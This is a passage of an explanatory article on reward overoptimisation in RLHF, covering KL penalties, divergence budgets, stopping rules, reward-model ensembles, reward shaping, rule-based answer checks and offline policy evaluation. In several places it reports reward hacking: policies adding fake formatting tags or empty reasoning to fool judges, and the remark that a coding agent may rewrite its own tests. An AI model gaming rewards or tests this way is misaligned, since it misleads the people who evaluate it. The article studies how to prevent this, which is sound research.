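As the case for staying close predicts, the penalty helped where the policy could exploit errors in the reward, and was useless or harmful where the reward was accurate. The benefit was greatest for the larger policy trained with the judge model. Without regularisation, policies trained with this judge learned to add extra brackets and made-up formatting tags that confused it. Several laboratories have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, though others keep it because it makes training more stable.

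The runs with a learned reward model used early stopping both with and without the penalty, so the penalty must have helped beyond what early stopping did. The training algorithm may explain why this result differs from the two null results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used an algorithm that clips large updates, as did Liu and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of outputs, so clipping would have had no effect. An explicit penalty may matter more when nothing else limits how fast the policy changes, but no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

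Ackermann and colleagues also found they could beat the standard penalty by periodically replacing its base policy with the current policy and continuing training. On the Reddit summary task, resetting raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed penalty they tried could match this, although in theory a smaller one should. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(r/λ), so the target after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of λ/i. Resetting improved three of the four models on that task but only one of three on general instructions. Their preferred method, which drops the KL penalty and discourages steep changes in reward instead, beat the standard penalty in every row of the table above.

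The formula for the optimum describes the policy that training is aiming for, but two runs with the same optimum can produce quite different policies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so it holds back good changes along with bad ones.

### The geometry of the fall

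*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an early-stopping rule that provably stops optimisation before the true reward falls. The rule is based on a geometric explanation of why the fall happens.

The argument concerns an agent that moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent takes an action in a given state at only the first and third steps, the entry for that state and action is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A policy's total expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the occupancy times the reward, so finding the best policy becomes a linear problem.

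The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. The natural measure of a proxy's quality is the angle between its direction and the true reward's, after removing any part of either reward that doesn't affect how policies compare. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

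Suppose training starts from a policy inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it can move straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward must rise too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn, because no policy exists on the other side. It continues along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall. The path turns again at further faces, and with each turn the proxy rises more slowly for the distance covered and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

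The path ends at the corner that is best for the proxy, and a small change in the proxy can change which corner that is. In the three-output example, which has one state and three actions, the polytope is a triangle with a corner for each policy that always gives the same output. Gans's proxy is 60% true reward and 40% spurious feature, and its best corner is "always third", with a true reward of 0.4. If the proxy were 62% true reward, its best corner would be "always first", with a true reward of 0.9. The two proxies produce almost the same policy under light optimisation, but under unlimited optimisation the 62% proxy leads to the best possible policy and the 60% proxy leads to the worst.

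To see how common the fall is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial worlds: grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees and worlds with random connections. For each world they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward and blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy at increasing strength, which gave 30,400 data points in total. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

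This figure is a poor guide to how often a language model would get worse, since it depends on the mix of worlds and proxies. But the researchers computed the agents' policies using a standard planning algorithm with an exact model of each world, rather than having the agents learn from limited data. The fall can therefore happen without any mistakes in training, if the proxy points in a somewhat wrong direction and the set of possible policies is limited.

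### A stopping rule and its price

The stopping rule requires the developer to supply an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the policy's next move is at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as θ + φ. The true reward can fall only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees, so the developer should stop as soon as φ exceeds 90° − θ. In measurable terms, this means stopping when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, the threshold is half the maximum rate.

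If θ is a correct bound, no true reward consistent with it falls before the stopping point. If the proxy's rate of gain also only decreases, as it does when training follows the steepest path, the rule selects the policy on that path with the highest worst-case true reward. In the experiments, where the researchers knew the angle, the rule kept the true reward from falling every time.

Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. The loss was smallest in the random worlds, where the median was close to zero, and largest in those with cliffs. It was also smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The losses occur because the rule stops when any candidate true reward would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward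 is essential.

The guarantee also depends entirely on θ. Underestimating the angle can lead to a result as bad as having no stopping rule, while overestimating it keeps training safe but stops it too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy. Occupancy measures must also be estimated, which in large environments may require a lot of computation and give noisy results.

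The three-output example also shows that the geometry ignores how likely each output is under the base policy. The angle between Gans's proxy and the true reward is exactly 90 degrees, even though their correlation on the base policy's outputs is 0.88. The angle gives all three outputs equal weight, while the correlation gives the rare third output almost none. Moving straight along the proxy's direction from the base policy raises the third output to 31% and leaves the true reward at 0.743, so the stopping rule would prevent a fall but gain nothing. The KL penalty reached 0.862 in the same example because it heavily penalises making a rare output common. This is a good reason to measure distance from a base policy that already carries some information about which outputs are sensible.

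### How much divergence the data can support

A September 2026 paper by Aouad and colleagues helps developers choose a divergence budget by relating it to the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. It shows that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats.

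Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. The base policy chooses among the relevant responses without any knowledge of their rewards. The optimised policy can use the M comparisons, and its average gain over the base policy is at most

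σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the divergence budget K. For any quantity f, the average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Let f be t times the reward's excess over its base-policy mean, for some t > 0. The reward is normal under the base policy, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2. This limit holds for every positive t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

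The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best possible policy would pick the best of the 2pM relevant responses. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

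Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to rank them all. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked, much as in best-of-n sampling. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The result has the same form when comparisons are noisy.

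Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies log M by 1.5 and its square root by about 1.22, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the ceiling by only about a fifth. The table gives values from the full formula, both when every comparison is relevant to every prompt and when only 1% of responses are relevant.

| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful budget, p = 1 | Ceiling on gain, p = 1 | Largest useful budget, p = 0.01 | Ceiling on gain, p = 0.01 |
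|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4σ | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ |

When the comparisons carry over less well from one prompt to another, the ceiling is lower and extra data make more difference. With p at 0.01, the hundredfold increase in data raises the ceiling by 37%.

The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score. They repeated this after reweighting the same samples to approximate the KL-penalised optimum.

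The square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score when the labels had no noise. With the smallest proxy and best-of-n sampling, it accounted for 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%) and slightly better when its labels were noisy. The square root of log M had a clearer advantage with the two larger proxies.

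The figure of a fifth also comes from the theory, not from measurement. A million comparisons is beyond the range of the experiments, and the fitted curves include a free constant that the theoretical ceiling lacks. The gold scores were not quite normally distributed, though the law still fitted well. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, rather than using earlier answers to pick the most useful ones.

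### Choosing a divergence budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one lets the policy move further from the base policy after the data can no longer support any gain. The theorem does not show that the true reward then falls. The ideal proxy in their proof gives unfamiliar responses an average score, so the true reward of a policy optimised against it would level off. A real reward model may give such responses very high scores, and optimising against it could then reduce the true reward.

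log(pM) is probably best treated as a rough guide to scale, because nobody knows p for a real set of comparisons and reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. The experiments also tested how high the gold score could go, not the budget at which it peaked, and their largest n corresponds to only about 8 nats. The more dependable lesson is that ten times as much data should add a couple of nats to a developer's budget rather than multiply it by ten.

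Most developers choose the budget by trial. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that much work on the method goes into how best to spend a "KL budget". One way is to train with several penalties and compare the results. For example, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tuned the penalty until the policy kept its helpfulness score and its outputs stayed about as varied as before. Within that range, the policies with larger divergence kept more of their safety training after later fine-tuning for other tasks, so a budget can be too small even when safety is the aim.

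Developers can also set the budget during training by watching for signs of trouble. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler that ends a run after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeps the best earlier version. In simulations it wrongly stopped about one healthy run in seventy, but the training curves were artificial, with the harmful ones modelled on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, on a real model with 7 billion parameters, stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better results than a fixed KL penalty, which restricted the policy throughout training. Such methods need an evaluation or detector that is more trustworthy than the proxy, and a developer who has one may prefer to use it to improve the reward.

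The budget should also cover any optimisation that happens after training. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that best-of-n sampling in a released product puts further optimisation pressure on an imperfect proxy. Choosing the best of 16 replies moves the output distribution up to 1.8 nats from the trained policy, and a limit that applies only during training does not cover this shift. However, Google DeepMind researchers argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that making a system optimise less strongly while in use would limit its planning and its performance in general, and they do not expect the benefit to justify that loss.

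## The case for correcting the reward instead

A limit on divergence leaves the proxy's errors uncorrected. Some researchers would rather fix those errors, because they see the proxy as the source of the problem. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* makes this point by contrasting overoptimisation with overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy really does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy was imperfect from the start.

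A tight limit can also prevent real gains, since a policy cannot become much better than the base policy without differing from it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers want the policy to move away from the base policy wherever they can be confident that doing so helps. It adds that the reward model is often trained on comparisons of another model's outputs, in which case staying near the base policy does not keep the policy's outputs close to the reward model's training data.

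In Gans's three-output example, no KL penalty raises the mean true reward above about 0.862, because every penalty weak enough to favour the first output also leaves some probability on the third. If the developer instead lowered the third output's proxy reward from 0.64 to its true value of 0.4, unlimited optimisation would settle on the first output and raise the mean true reward to 0.9.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs

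The developer first has to find the error. A reward model tends to be wrong about outputs that were rare in its training data, and a policy that exploits such an error makes those outputs common. People who compare samples from the current policy will therefore see those outputs. In Gans's example, best-of-8 selection raises the share of pairs that include the third output from about 4% to about 28%. Labellers would usually prefer the other output in those pairs, and a reward model refitted to their choices would score the third output lower.

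Repeated relabelling is a cycle of collecting comparisons on the current policy's outputs, refitting the reward model and optimising the policy against it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of this cycle. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the labellers, the policy had 410 million parameters, and each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

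After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those distances if each round restarted from the base policy. Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Pooling also gives the reward model more data, which helps whatever their source. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also did much better than the first-round model, so the source of the comparisons seems to matter as well as their number.

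A better reward did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When the researchers continued training from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting each round from a blend of old and new policies gave steady improvement, but it never caught up with a full restart. But restarting discards the last policy's progress each round.

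### Scoring with several reward models

New labels are expensive, so researchers have also tried to get more out of existing ones. One way is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random settings. Their scores should agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree where the models are extrapolating, so disagreement is a warning that a high score is unreliable.

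*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows the result of each for two invented outputs, with half the variance subtracted in the last column.

| Output | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
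|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

One model's mistake is enough to put output A ahead on the mean. The other two rules favour output B.

The scores must be on a common scale before anyone combines them like this. Under the Bradley–Terry model only differences between scores matter, so two reward models can make identical predictions while one gives every reply to a prompt ten points more than the other. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.

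Coste and colleagues used a set-up like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five reward models. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human labellers disagree about that often. They ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Scoring by the ensemble's minimum or by the variance rule showed no overoptimisation with clean or noisy labels, but scoring by the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

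Overoptimisation was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, 20 times as strong, and ended with a clearly lower gold score. This is some of the most direct evidence that a tight limit gives up real gains, and that a better reward lets the developer loosen the limit.

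### Errors that every model shares

The five reward models in each of those ensembles came from the same pretrained language model, and a gold model, rather than people, supplied the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues tested more diverse ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

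All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for a chat assistant. Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to make the same mistakes.

More diverse ensembles therefore did better. With best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models produced summaries that beat the base policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and those with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same human choices, so all three figures may be too high. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on those choices also found ensembles better, but it showed more reward hacking under reinforcement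 learning. Averaging the members' rewards worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse, unlike in the experiments with the gold model.

Even the diverse ensembles failed when every member wrongly scored the same change as an improvement, because there was then no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five such cases. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the model's replies were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer to get wrong.

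Adding models to an ensemble reduces their independent errors but not a bias they all share. Suppose each model's score equals the true reward plus a shared bias b and an independent error with variance s². The mean of k scores then has an error of b on average, with variance s²/k. Five models cut the typical size of the independent error by more than half, and a hundred cut it by 90%, but b stays the same. The spread between the models' scores measures only s. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one the true reward would produce if the models are unbiased, or the one their biased average would produce if they share a bias.

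Combining reward models from successive rounds of relabelling has not helped much either. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, averaging the scores from every round's reward model was no better than using the newest model alone when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, ensembles did almost as well as pooling the data, but they need every model to run throughout training. Theorists have also proposed optimising against the worst of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons, but this cannot rule out an error that the comparisons support.

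### Limiting what extreme scores can earn

A developer can also keep the reward model unchanged and change how training uses its scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward used in training should have an upper bound, and should rise quickly at first and then flatten out. Its method takes the difference d between the score of the policy's reply and that of a reference reply from the base policy, and converts it into 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the new reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's reply to the reference. Raising d from zero to three adds 0.45 to the reward, but raising it from three to ten adds less than 0.05, so the policy gains little from extremely high scores.

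The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on about 33,000 prompts and had another language model compare the trained model's replies with those of the base policy. The win rates below are corrected for length, and 50% means no change from the base policy.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
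| Score from a model that averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Probability of beating the reference reply | 70.8% |

The contrast is large partly because the researchers compared the policies after a full pass through the data, by which time training on the raw score had ruined the policy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that reshaping did little to improve the best version reached during training. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the developer does not have to stop at exactly the right moment. They found similar benefits with two larger models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, but little benefit with a third model that did not collapse under the raw score. In 200 comparisons, two of the researchers preferred the trained policy about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

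Reshaping does not correct the proxy's ranking. A higher score still earns a higher reward, so the third output in Gans's example would still have the highest reward. Reshaping can make a KL penalty more dependable, because the penalised optimum raises the odds of one output against another by a factor of e^(d/λ), where d is the difference in reshaped reward and cannot exceed 1. With λ at 0.2, the factor is at most 148 however wrong the reward model is. But Fu and colleagues set λ at 0.005, which gives a limit of e^200, too high to restrain the policy. The benefit in their experiments therefore probably came from steadier training. They suspect this too, because very large rewards destabilise the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward, and because reshaping helped less with an algorithm that has no critic.

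### Replacing the reward model with a check

Some tasks don't need a learned reward. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run tests on a piece of code. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. It uses this rule because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking.

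Such a check is only as good as its ability to recognise a right answer. Mathematical expressions can take many equivalent forms, so the *DAPO* team rewrote their problems to have whole-number answers. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the new version asked for a + b + c. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which its rule could not assess well. Both projects corrected the reward partly by choosing tasks that suited it.

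### Why some recipes dropped the KL penalty

Both of these recipes, published in March 2025, also removed the KL penalty, as did a third published that month. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest argument for doing so. Unlike a learned reward model, a rule that compares answers is just as accurate on unfamiliar outputs, so the penalty isn't needed to keep the policy close to familiar ones. Removing it also saves the memory and computing time needed to run a copy of the base policy during training.

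*DAPO* removes the penalty for a different reason. It considers the restriction unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Its model scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base for twice as many steps. However, the paper's breakdown of the gains does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

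Hu and colleagues tested the penalty separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty in the reward, with it in the training loss, and without it. The version without the penalty was the most stable and scored highest on average across three benchmarks. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' finding that a penalty was useless or harmful with a fixed rule. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) continues the practice of using a rule to check answers and no penalty.

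The argument about accuracy leaves out the KL penalty's effect on which accurate policy is optimal. A pass-or-fail reward gives the same top score to every policy that is always right, including one that uses the same line of reasoning every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base policy with its wrong answers filtered out and its right ones in their original proportions. If the base policy is right 10% of the time, the filtered policy's KL divergence from the base policy is only log 10, or about 2.3 nats. With a penalty of 0.2, the optimal policy is already about 94% accurate.

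Some later experiments suggest that the penalty is worth keeping for such reasons. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without one and a penalty as small as 0.0001 prevented this. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later deteriorated, and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty for long training runs and periodically reset the policy it measures divergence from. The paper suggests that removing the penalty makes more sense when training starts from a raw base model, whereas its own starting model could already reason coherently. The disagreement is thus mostly about stability and forgetting, and has little to do with whether the check is accurate.

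### Reward hacking in the checks

Hu and colleagues write that a minimal rule "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". This is plausible for a rule that only compares final answers, but less so once developers add to it. The visual-spatial project also rewarded replies for having a reasoning section before the answer, and some replies satisfied the format with an empty section. The researchers then added a reward for length, which some replies earned with extra formatting tags instead of more reasoning.

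Another common addition is a language model that recognises right answers in forms a strict rule would reject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several such verifiers during maths training, using GPT-4o as an independent judge. One small model, specially trained as a verifier, had scored very well on a fixed test set. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgements, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. Most of the replies it wrongly accepted were a single symbol or gibberish. Neither a plain rule nor a verifier without the special training failed this way. As with a learned reward model, high accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how the verifier would behave once a policy was trained against it.

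Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that even a perfectly accurate answer check gives a correct guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a careful derivation. A policy that can act on its surroundings, such as a coding agent, may also rewrite the tests used to score it.

### Whether correction can keep pace

The visual-spatial example suggests a general objection, that each correction only moves the error elsewhere. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and their evaluators adapt to each other and often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. If the objection holds, a developer who corrects the reward and then optimises harder may be no better off.

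The reply is that some errors can remain, as long as they are far enough away that the policy does not reach them before the next correction. Repeated relabelling does seem to push them back. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, proxy and gold scores drifted apart at large divergences in every round, but fastest in the first. A little overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method tested, so the experiment supports the claim that correction can keep pace with the policy, but not that it eventually removes every error.

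It is also a favourable test, because the policy was tiny by current standards and fresh labels from a gold model will expose any error that comes from missing data. But if human labellers prefer longer or more confident replies, asking them again about the current policy's outputs would only repeat the error. Developers can deal with such mistakes only by improving the judgements, for instance by giving labellers more time, better tools or a way to check the facts.

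## The case for testing on recorded data before release

A developer who has limited the policy's divergence and corrected the reward still does not know whether the new policy is better than the old one. Releasing it would show this, but would harm users if it turned out to be worse. Offline evaluation estimates how well the new policy would perform before it is released, using records of an earlier policy's decisions and their results. It suits companies that run advertising and recommendation systems, because they already record very large numbers of such decisions.

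### What the log must contain

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) describe the basic difficulty of testing on recorded data. At each step a system observes a context, such as what a website knows about a visitor, takes an action, and receives a reward for that action only. A news site that shows a reader a football story learns whether the reader clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on the tax story it might have shown instead. The developer therefore cannot simply replay the log to test a new policy, because that policy would often have chosen differently.

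The policy that made the recorded decisions is called the logging policy. To correct for the difference between its choices and those of the new policy, the developer needs the probability that the logging policy would take each recorded action. A developer who controls the system can store these probabilities with each decision. Otherwise the developer has to estimate them, and any errors carry over into the result.

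The log must also cover the new policy's actions, meaning that the logging policy must have some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same context. If a site has never shown tax stories to young readers, its log contains no evidence about how they would respond, however long it is. A policy that always takes the same action in the same context therefore makes a poor logging policy. Many companies choose actions at random for a small share of traffic, partly to get a log with good coverage.

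### Estimating a new policy's average reward

The direct method is one way to fill the gaps in the recorded data. It trains a model to predict the reward of any action in any context, then averages the predictions over the new policy's choices. Like a reward model, this model is least reliable for actions that were rare in its data, and the new policy may prefer those actions.

Inverse propensity scoring avoids predictions and reweights the recorded rewards instead. Write b(a|x) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in context x, and p(a|x) for the probability under the new policy. Record k, with context x_k, action a_k and reward r_k, gets the weight

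w_k = p(a_k|x_k) / b(a_k|x_k).

Each logged reward r is weighted by p/b, where p is the probability that the new policy would take the action and b is the probability that the logging policy would. An action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double, and one it would never take is ignored. Since the logging policy takes the action with probability b, the action contributes b × (p/b) × r = p × r on average, as it would under the new policy. The estimate is therefore correct on average if the probabilities are right and the logging policy has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

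The estimate can still be far off in any one sample. Suppose a site's logging policy shows advertisement B one time in five and advertisement A the rest of the time. In a log of ten visits, B happened to appear three times, and two of those visitors clicked. The developer wants to evaluate a policy that always shows B, so each B visit has a weight of 5 and each A visit a weight of zero. A model trained on other data predicts that half of all visitors would click on B. In the table, r̂(x, a) is that model's prediction for one action and r̂(x, p) is its average prediction over the new policy's actions.

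| Estimator | Formula | Estimated click rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | (1/n) Σ r̂(x_k, p) | 50% |
| Inverse propensity | (1/n) Σ w_k r_k | 100% |
| Self-normalised | Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k | 67% |
| Doubly robust | (1/n) Σ [r̂(x_k, p) + w_k (r_k − r̂(x_k, a_k))] | 75% |

The inverse-propensity estimate is 100% even though one of the three visitors did not click, because B appeared more often than expected. If all three had clicked, it would have been 150%. The self-normalised estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of records, so the result stays within the range of the rewards in the log. This introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

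*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* recommends self-normalisation for training policies directly on logs, because the ordinary estimator suffers from "propensity overfitting". When rewards are positive, a policy can raise its inverse-propensity estimate by putting more probability on the logged actions, whether good or bad, so optimisation can exploit the estimate like any other proxy. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues that correcting the estimate by subtraction works better than correcting it by division.

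The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct their errors. It is right on average if either the predictions or the logging probabilities are right. Dudík and colleagues found that it gave less variable estimates than the older methods and led to better policies. The estimator still needs coverage, because it cannot use the log to correct a prediction about an action that never appears there.

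### How distance from the logging policy uses up data

Even a large log may contain little information about a particular policy. Suppose the logging policy chose among five actions with equal probability and recorded 10,000 events. A deterministic new policy would match the logged action in about 2,000 of them, and the other 8,000 would have a weight of zero. With a success rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), or about 0.67 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points. That is too wide to detect an improvement from 10% to 10.5% reliably. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take almost 70,000 events, or nearly 280,000 if there were 20 actions.

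If the new policy has KL divergence K from the logging policy, a log of n records is worth at most n × e^(−K) records from the new policy itself. This uses a common measure of a weighted log's worth, its effective sample size, which for a large log is the number of records divided by the average squared weight. The average squared weight under the logging policy equals the average weight under the new policy. That average is at least e^K, because K is the average logarithm of the weight under the new policy, and the average of a quantity is never less than e raised to the average of its logarithm. In the example K is log 5, and 10,000 events are worth 2,000.

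A million records give an effective sample size of at most 368,000 when the new policy diverges from the logging policy by 1 nat, about 2,500 at 6 nats and 45 at 10 nats. Offline evaluation is therefore most informative about policies close to the logging policy, so keeping to a small divergence budget also makes the new policy easier to test.

Within that range, testing on recorded data can catch damage that does not show up in the proxy reward. In Gans's three-output example, best-of-64 sampling raises the mean proxy reward while the mean true reward falls from 0.743 to 0.537, at a divergence of 2.45 nats. About 20 of 1,000 outputs from the base policy would be the harmful third output, each with a weight of about 36. If people judged all 1,000 accurately, the inverse-propensity estimate would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.13, narrow enough to show that the true reward had fallen.

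### Approving a policy only if a lower bound beats the baseline

A policy's estimated value may exceed the baseline by luck. High-confidence evaluation therefore computes a lower bound that the policy's true value exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The policy passes only if that bound is above the baseline.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed a bound for policies that make a series of decisions. The weight of a series is the product of the ratios p/b at every step, so it can become very large. In their test, a simulated car had to build up momentum to climb a hill in 20 steps. Its rewards lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted reward could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. The largest weighted reward in 100,000 runs was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

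Two of the three existing bounds that they tried were useless here because they depend on the largest possible value. One of them guaranteed only that the policy's value was above −5.8 million, although everyone knew that it could not be below zero. Thomas and colleagues lowered every weighted reward above some cap c to c. Doing so can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. If the n capped values have mean m and standard deviation s, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's value is at least

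m − s √(2 log(2/δ) / n) − 7c log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

A high cap makes the last term large, but a low one reduces m. The cap was chosen on a twentieth of the data, and the bound was computed on the rest. For the car, this guaranteed a value of at least 0.154, compared with 0.055 from the third existing bound, which depends only on the largest value observed.

This kind of certainty requires a lot of data. In the five-action example, where weighted rewards cannot exceed 5, a new policy would need an estimated success rate of about 12.6% to win approval over a 10% baseline. Thomas and colleagues also needed a lot of data in a simulator of a large company's website, built from real visitor data. The existing advertising policy earned 0.0765 clicks per series of 20 advertisements and the new one earned 0.086, an improvement of 12%. The method needed 2 million recorded series to show with 95% confidence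 that the new policy was better, and the lower bound on its clicks per series was then only 0.077. With 5 million series, the bound rose to 0.0803. Collecting this much data was feasible because the website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but few organisations have so much traffic.

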